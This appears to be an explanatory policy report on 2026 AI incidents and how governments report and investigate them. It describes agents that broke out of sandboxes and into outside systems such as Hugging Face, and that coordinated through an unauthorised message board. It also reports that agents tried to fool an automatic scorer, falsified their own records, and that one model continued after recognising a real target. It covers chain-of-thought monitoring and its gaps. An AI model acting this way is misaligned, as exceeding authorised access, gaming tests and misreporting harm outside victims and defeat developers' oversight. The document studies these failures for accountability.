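In lawsuits like the Raines', families ask courts to judge from one person's history, and a more recent case shows how persuasive such a history can be. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account, which no court has tested. He had no history of mental illness, and for almost three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for things like homework and hiking routes. In January he started asking it about Stoic philosophy, and over three months the conversations turned to nihilism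 and then to suicide. Twenty-three days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and nobody alerted his parents.

If that account is accurate, it counters part of OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, because there were no known earlier problems to blame. The sequence is consistent with what his parents believe, but also with other explanations. A teenager who is becoming depressed may start to read about nihilism and ask a chatbot about it, and families often don't know that a child is depressed. His chatbot conversations were recorded, while other events in his life may not have been, so anyone reconstructing his last months will tend to overstate the chatbot's role.

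The case for acting without proof of cause is that a regulator doesn't need to know why someone died to see that a product failed. If a 15-year-old asks about ending his life and the safeguards don't work, the company should fix them, whether or not working safeguards would have saved him. Drug regulators accept reports of suspected reactions on the same principle. Waiting for proof can also do harm, as it did with the painkiller rofecoxib.

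As with drug approval, the objection is that regulators hear from the people a product harmed, not from those it helped. Someone whom a chatbot kept alive has no reason to sue. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3% of them said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and relied on what users believed about themselves, so it is no stronger evidence than the families' accounts. But if those 30 or so students are right, a ban would take away something that helped them.

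The objection is much stronger against bans than against repairs. Making a safeguard work as well in the hundredth message as in the first takes little away from people the chatbot helps. Barring teenagers from chatbots might take away a lot, and individual cases can't show whether a ban would save more teenagers than it harmed.

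## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser and a command line, so that it can carry out tasks in many steps instead of only answering questions. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside them.

In 2026, agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. The cause of a break-in is usually much easier to establish than the cause of a suicide, because both the developer and the victim have records of what happened. But in several of these cases, nobody looked at those records for months.

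### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had got into part of the system behind its live service over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software detected the attack. The company reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents ran on or whose they were.

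Safeguards on other companies' AI models slowed the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but these blocked its requests, which looked too much like requests for help planning an attack. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

Hugging Face noticed the attack but did not know that the agents belonged to OpenAI, and neither did OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents taking a test of hacking ability. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those login details after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility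 the next day.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the damage. Between 11 and 13 July its agents had run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face had found no sign that the agents tampered with its public models and datasets.

### What the agents were trying to do

The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a joint report after three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages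 and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

About 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure everything they could do.

Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software through one particular flaw, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

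OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. METR found that the agents did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the secret text that counted as a correct answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text.

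Since the agents already had the answers, it makes more sense to prevent such incidents by removing the impossible tasks, or by training agents to stop and report when a task can't be done. If the agents had been looking for solutions, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding them better.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One wrote, "Clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

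### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own account gives the dates:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- On 26 May, agents reached the internet without permission. At about that time an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw some of the forbidden internet access.
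- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in the hacking test but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a piece of shared software, staff found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, the agents were back on the internet.

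Just as the reactor's manufacturer did not warn other plants after the Davis-Besse near miss, one team at OpenAI did not pass the warning to another. The people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance, so they treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. They fixed the software, but the agents still had impossible tasks and kept looking for ways around them.

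OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on this test. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, and an attack that developers have already studied is easier to catch than a new one. The hospital sepsis tool had a similar advantage when it did well on records that contained part of the answer.

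### Anthropic looks through its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did. When Claude came across real organisations online, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, it got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, its code ran on 15 real computers.

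Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The office of US Representative Casar published a letter to Anthropic arguing that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's first search also missed one of the four known cases. Financial News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Case of 'AI Hacking External Systems'* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a test in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. Anthropic then extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That result is reassuring only to the extent that the new search would have recognised a break-in, and the first search had missed one.

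| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | From April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Developer knew | 20 July | 24 July | August |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July by Anthropic | 9 September by Anthropic |
| From break-in to developer knowing | 9 days | About 3 months for the earliest | About 7 months |
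| From developer knowing to its disclosure | 1 day | 6 days | Between 9 and 39 days |

The companies disclosed these break-ins fairly soon after finding them. Most of the delay came before they found them, when the evidence was already in their own records. Anthropic started looking for the April case about three months after it happened and found it about a day later.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in this case had deliberately given the model internet access.

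### How much investigators could see

These incidents were unusually easy to understand once someone investigated, because an agent's transcript, unlike a cockpit recording, includes the reasoning it wrote before each action. This reasoning helped Anthropic distinguish agents that misunderstood where they were from agents that recognised a real target and carried on.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic pointed out that the three cases were not a controlled comparison, so they cannot show that newer models behave better.

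Anthropic's interpretation also seems to have changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). In September, after a longer assessment, it wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5. Even when complete transcripts show exactly what a model did, people can take weeks to decide what kind of failure it was.

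Some of the agents had altered the OpenAI records, a problem that crash investigators rarely face. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries. Those it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seem to have been trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden changes.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also far too much for three people to read, since many were millions of words or word fragments long. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warned that this model's analysis often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and might have made the agents look better than they were.

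OpenAI decided how much the investigators could see. It set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

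In OpenAI's favour, it invited METR back twice. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, then a much fuller set after METR pointed out the gaps. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also acknowledged that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by thinking about whether a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

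The NTSB can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. A regulator would most need to know these two things, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded them.

### Repairs and pauses

Both companies stopped some of their work while they made changes. OpenAI shut down the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It also paused some AI training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it began its search, and paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026).

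The repairs addressed several different weaknesses:

- OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its sandboxes and restricted their access to the internet.
- It began to require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
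- It expanded training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and started building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.
- Anthropic planned new rules for outside testers and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.
- It also added a test that deliberately recreates part of its own mistake, with a wrongly configured environment and a task that has no permitted solution.

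OpenAI's experience in July shows why it needed more than one kind of repair. The repair of 5 and 6 July dealt with known flaws, but on 8 July the agents got out of the sandbox through a new one. They were again responding to an impossible task by looking for a way out. On 19 July, copies of another internal model regained control of the same shared software, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

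In all three cases, a model took actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws, Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open by mistake, and the British testers had deliberately provided internet access. Developers can close a known opening quickly, much as a robotaxi company can update the software across its fleet, but they can't close openings they don't know about.

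OpenAI can withdraw a model within days, as it did here, but changing a model's tendency to probe forbidden parts of a system is harder because training may have strengthened it. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model, it found that such attempts had become more common and that training had then reinforced them. A replacement trained on similar tasks may learn the same habit.

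OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, 25 days after it published its plans, so its first round of repairs had not ended the problem. But it was still upgrading some of its systems in late August, so the incident does not show that the finished controls would fail.

### Checking whether a repair has worked

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers in checking repairs, because they can run a test again thousands of times. Anthropic's first search found three separate incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. By the 3/n rule, the number of clean runs needed to show that the rate has fallen is:

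n = 3 / (3 / 141,006) = 141,006 runs

Counting the six runs in which Claude broke into something separately would halve the answer. But four of them were the same test going wrong in the same way, so they were hardly independent.

A clean record would still be hard to interpret. If Anthropic first made sure that the sandbox had no internet connection, 141,006 clean runs would show that the sandbox had contained Claude, but they would be weak evidence of what Claude might do if someone left another connection open. Anthropic's new test, which includes a deliberate mistake, comes closer to measuring that. OpenAI has also built a test of how often its agents attack the systems around them, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the same instructions and supporting software as in ChatGPT.

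However, tests have to be safe, so their targets are usually fake. Mythos 5 carried on because it had concluded that its real target was fake. A model might behave better or worse in a simulation than on the real internet, and developers can't run thousands of trials against real companies to find out. Each new model also needs fresh testing, as each new version of Waymo's software does.

### Useful near misses or a new routine?

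On a hopeful reading, these incidents were useful near misses. They caused real but limited damage and exposed weaknesses that a more harmful attack could have used. OpenAI announced that it was responsible a day after tracing the break-in to its agents, and published a detailed report five weeks later. Anthropic started its own search within two days of OpenAI's announcement, whereas United's warning never reached TWA.

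OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a limited event that it took as evidence of greater danger. One of the three investigators agreed in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it might be the last such warning.

Alternatively, such failures may be becoming routine. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their limits in May and June, and the company kept running them. Several of its researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The advice on 27 June that the hacking test could continue may reflect the same false reassurance that followed the close encounters near Reagan Airport, but OpenAI has not published enough about that decision to confirm this.

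The number of disclosures doesn't show whether break-ins are becoming more common. Most of them came out between July and September because Hugging Face noticed an attack and developers then searched old records. The last case that Anthropic disclosed was the earliest to happen. More reports may mean only that people are looking harder, as can happen with reports of drug side effects. To measure a trend, someone would need to search every developer's records in the same way and know how many runs each had done.

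Anthropic learned from another company's failure in two days, which fits the hopeful interpretation better than OpenAI's response to its own agents does. OpenAI had evidence of their behaviour for almost two months before it shut down the test, and it had already repaired the software and restarted once.

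## Which AI incidents are counted, reported and investigated

The public learned about the 2026 break-ins because Hugging Face noticed one and AI developers then published what they found in their own records. For most other AI failures, the only public record is a database that editors or software compile mainly from news stories.

### What the public databases count

Two of the main collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains how their definitions of an incident differ. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so it includes unproven allegations and near misses, such as a robotaxi stopping a foot short of a child. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, such as an injury, a breach of someone's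 rights or disruption of critical infrastructure.

Both collections depend heavily on journalists. The OECD's monitor scans reputable news outlets. The AI Incident Database also lets anyone report a case, and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses at least 19 times in Austin during part of a school year, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Either could be one entry or many. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents among the field's unsolved problems.

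All this makes a rising count hard to interpret. The number of incidents in a database is roughly:

recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone records

Suppose a company halves its chatbot's failure rate while people use the chatbot three times as much and journalists become twice as likely to report each failure. The number of reported failures triples (½ × 3 × 2 = 3), even though each conversation is safer. Someone who sees only that number can't tell whether the chatbot's failure rate has halved or tripled.

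Researchers need to know the exposure to separate these explanations, but outside driverless cars they rarely do. Santoro's essay on missing denominators describes this problem. A hospital may know how many patients its software assessed, but nobody adds up the figures for all hospitals. Anthropic's statement that it had searched 141,006 test runs was useful partly because AI companies seldom publish such a number alongside their failures.

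Listed companies' official filings to investors are a poor substitute for safety reports. When researchers traced 307 AI incidents to 21 listed US companies, they found only seven of the incidents, about 2%, in the companies' filings. This doesn't show that the companies broke the law. US securities rules require them to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a failure that ruins one person's life may make no visible difference to a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

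Companies don't always know about their own failures either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### A harm that its victims cannot see

People can only report a failure they notice. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs at a large employer, and its software selects 100 of the men for interview but only 70 of the women. If the software had treated the women as it treated the men, another 30 of them would have got interviews. But 930 women receive the same rejection, and each has only about a 3% chance of being one of those 30. None of them can tell whether she is, and neither could a journalist who interviewed all 930.

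The employer could find the problem in minutes by comparing the two selection rates, if it had kept the records and thought to look. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's own staff, who could see how the tool scored people, found the fault.

A database built from news stories will contain many robotaxi crashes and few cases of biased hiring, regardless of which is more common. The heart attacks that rofecoxib caused were hidden in the same way.

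### What the law requires companies to report

Governments can fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act contains two such requirements. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software and some medical devices. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which SB 53 defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois has a similar law.

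| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
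| Recipient | National regulators | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Near misses | No | No | Only some cases of deception by a model | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| Publication | Not required | Not required | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly report by the office |

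Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers almost nothing. The EU did not postpone Article 55, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it.

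Once the high-risk rules apply, bias in hiring software could become reportable, because the definition of a serious incident includes breaking laws that protect fundamental rights. But the reporting deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never compares selection rates between groups will have nothing to report.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the reporting trigger at death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators then replaced this with California's definition, so a company that knows whether an event is reportable in one state will usually know whether it is reportable in the other.

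### Would the Hugging Face intrusion have been reportable?

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers and copied private code, but nobody was physically hurt. This makes the case a useful test of the laws' wording. Under the EU definition, an AI system has to cause one of four kinds of harm, directly or indirectly:

- **Death or serious harm to someone's health.** The intrusion caused neither.
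- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Many AI developers rely on Hugging Face, but it is not a power grid or a hospital, and it recovered.
- **A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.** This might apply if the internal data that the agents obtained included personal information about Europeans, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right.
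- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The agents copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face still has the code, so lawyers could argue about whether copying it seriously harmed property.

Article 73 would not have applied anyway, because a model taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system under the Act, but Article 55 might have. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code goes further than the definition by naming serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, which companies should first report within five days.

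However, the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and nearly all the agents were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model. A few were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but a duty that depends on those few is a weak basis for reporting the whole event.

California's definition also has four parts:

- **Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury.** Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Nobody was injured, so it doesn't matter whether the agents reached any.
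- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** The law reserves this term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- **Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but again nobody was injured.
- **A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.** This requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must not occur in a test designed to produce it.

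Only the deception clause could plausibly apply. Some agents put false entries in their records, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not lying to OpenAI. But METR concluded that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a test scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. Although it called the event a warning shot, it could also deny that the deception, as opposed to the hacking, showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

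So the intrusion was probably not reportable in California. New York's law was not yet in force, but it uses the same definition, so the intrusion would probably not have been reportable there either. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes SB 53's threshold as a high bar and reports that advocates of stricter regulation want to lower it to cover more events like the recent hacks.

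OpenAI made its public announcement one day after it traced the attack to its own agents, sooner than any of the deadlines would have required. A reporting duty could have made more difference in May, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission and some of its staff saw part of what the agents were doing.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, might have covered that earlier event. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, but it counts loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights even if no one is hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred.

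If agents reaching the internet without permission on 26 May counted as a loss of control, and OpenAI's staff recognised it that day, a report would have been due on 29 May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the bill's definitions don't explain "loss of control", so a company might decide that an agent that gets past one network restriction is still under control because staff can switch it off.

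A narrower bill from June, before the intrusion, covers the behaviour more explicitly. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days about models that "attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown", according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Even unsuccessful attempts would count, but the Commerce Department would first have to designate which models are covered.

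Any such deadline works only if the developer is looking for incidents. OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the break-in happened in June and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said that the company told his government only on 10 September, by writing to a general email inbox. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have reported the break-in to the US government in August at the earliest, and the rule would not by itself have required the company to tell Australia.

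### How lawmakers responded

OpenAI itself called for changes to SB 53. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen the law's reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked them how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies and an emergency "kill switch". Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included outside audits and a kill switch, saying it might hold back innovation.

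The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News, they would expand incident reporting, require companies to undergo independent safety testing throughout training and use, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap companies' use of AI to design its own successors. California's legislators would still have to turn the recommendations into law, and Newsom had raised the possibility of calling a special session for this.

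The FRONTIER Act appeared in Congress two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces it to a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the earlier draft allowed 15 days for reports, so the deadline became much shorter between June and July.

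The bill would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting requirements on AI developers. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress had passed the bill in this form, California might have been unable to adopt the wider reporting requirement that its experts recommended in November.

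Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she outlined a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it would also expand incident reporting. They add that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

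Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, so supporters of stronger rules have a reason to wait for the new Congress in January. Any current bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over the agents' hacks, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

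### Who would investigate

After an incident is reported to a government, someone still has to work out why it happened. Three outside investigators did this after the Hugging Face intrusion, on terms OpenAI set. Two bills would instead create a permanent federal board for this work.

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would put a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure.

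| | NTSB (aviation) | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent agency | Independent, coordinating with the Secretary of Commerce | Inside CISA |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate, no more than three from one party | Five, confirmed by the Senate, no more than three from one party | The bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Getting evidence | Subpoena | Subpoena | The bill sets rules on access to information |
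| Starting an investigation | Federal law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Majority vote, using published criteria |
| Publication | Public reports and recommendations | Public reports and recommendations | Recommendations, with regular oversight by Congress |
| Power to regulate or punish | None | None | None |

Markey's bill copies much of the NTSB's structure. The board's subpoena power would matter most in a case like OpenAI's, where the company limited what investigators could see. A board with that power could have demanded the records from May. It would also have engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts on staff.

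The ROOT CAUSE board would be part of CISA, so it would be less independent when investigating the government's own mistakes. If attackers broke into a federal network that CISA was helping to defend, the board would have to judge its own agency. Congress made the NTSB independent because of this kind of conflict.

The United States has tried a cyber board without that independence. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, set up the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate, but it still produced a harsh report on Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A board set up by its own law, with fixed terms for its members, is harder to close during an investigation.

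Both proposals are about cybersecurity, so neither board would investigate a teenager's suicide or biased hiring software. Even the Hugging Face case might not qualify automatically. Johnson says the Markey board would cover AI hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, while ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says it would also cover other systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company that mainly runs a website for sharing models. An agent that breaks into a small firm may reveal the same flaw as one that breaks into a power company, so a board that chooses cases by how important the victim is will miss some of the most useful ones.

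The FRONTIER Act would instead require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would assess safety measures at least every six months, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. This is much closer to what METR asked for after its own limited review, since a verifier could trace a problem from the incident back to training and then check the repair. However, the developer would choose and pay the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this, the bill would require verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and allow the government to revoke their licences.

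### Choices in designing a reporting system

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim looked at how other industries had handled these problems in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They compared nine incident-reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that the designer of a system has to make:

1. What the system is for, such as learning or enforcement.
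2. Who reports, and to whom.
3. Which types of incident to include.
4. Whether to include near misses and hazards or only actual harm.
5. Whether reporting is compulsory.
6. Whether the people who report stay anonymous.
7. What happens after a report arrives.

The purpose of incident reporting affects how it should be set up. If the purpose is to punish companies that break rules, reporting has to be compulsory and the recipient has to know who is reporting. But these requirements discourage the people who know most from reporting near misses that nobody else saw. Aviation therefore keeps NASA's confidential reports separate from the NTSB's investigations.

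Most proposals for AI start with compulsory reports from companies to a government department. The FRONTIER Act would have developers report to the Commerce Department, which could also adjust the rules they must follow and suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could therefore act on the reports, but companies would be giving evidence to their own regulator. State attorneys general could also ask for the reports, and could sue a developer for up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's transparency and reporting requirements.

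The bill does let members of the public send confidential reports, which could help an engineer who has seen something managers want to ignore. Markey's proposal is closer to NASA's system. His board would run a voluntary, anonymised channel for near misses, open to individuals as well as organisations. An engineer at OpenAI who saw agents using a message board in May could have reported it through such a channel, even if the company had judged it too minor for a formal report.

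What an incident report must contain matters as much as who receives it. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. Officials could add further questions by regulation, such as how many times the company had run the same kind of test. The answers would supply the exposure figure that public databases lack.

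Causes are harder to record on a form. The European Commission's draft template begins with simple questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves the root cause for a later report. Sidhu and colleagues compare it with longer forms from the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which have categories for the type of failure. An early report with a few open questions is quick to write but may contain little information. A form with dozens of boxes can push staff to pick a cause before they know it, and early explanations may be disputed later, as when METR contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

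### Sharing lessons between companies

Under the laws and bills described above, a detailed report would usually go to a government office and stay there. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to send Congress a yearly summary, starting by January 2028, that leaves out company names, trade secrets and details that might weaken security. California's summaries are similar.

A yearly summary is too slow and too vague to help an engineer avoid another company's mistake. Anthropic began to search its records two days after OpenAI's announcement because the announcement described what had happened. If Anthropic had learned of the incident only from an anonymous line in a report the following year, it might have taken months longer to find its own break-ins. Anonymity would also do little to hide a company's identity, since only about five companies would fall into the FRONTIER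 Act's top category and most people in the industry could guess which of them a distinctive incident involved.

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would, judging by its name, be a way to share findings about AI systems. Such an exchange would need rules about who can see a finding and how soon. If a developer finds a way out of a widely used type of sandbox, other developers should hear within hours so that they can close it, but publishing the details that day would also help attackers. Security researchers often tell the affected companies first and the public later for this reason.

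An exchange also needs members who contribute. Nuclear operators share reports of their failures through INPO partly because an accident at one plant could close them all. AI companies have some of the same incentive, since the 2026 break-ins led to calls to regulate the whole industry. But they also compete to release better models, and a detailed account of a failure can reveal how a company trains its models.

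### Cost, liability and incidents with many agents

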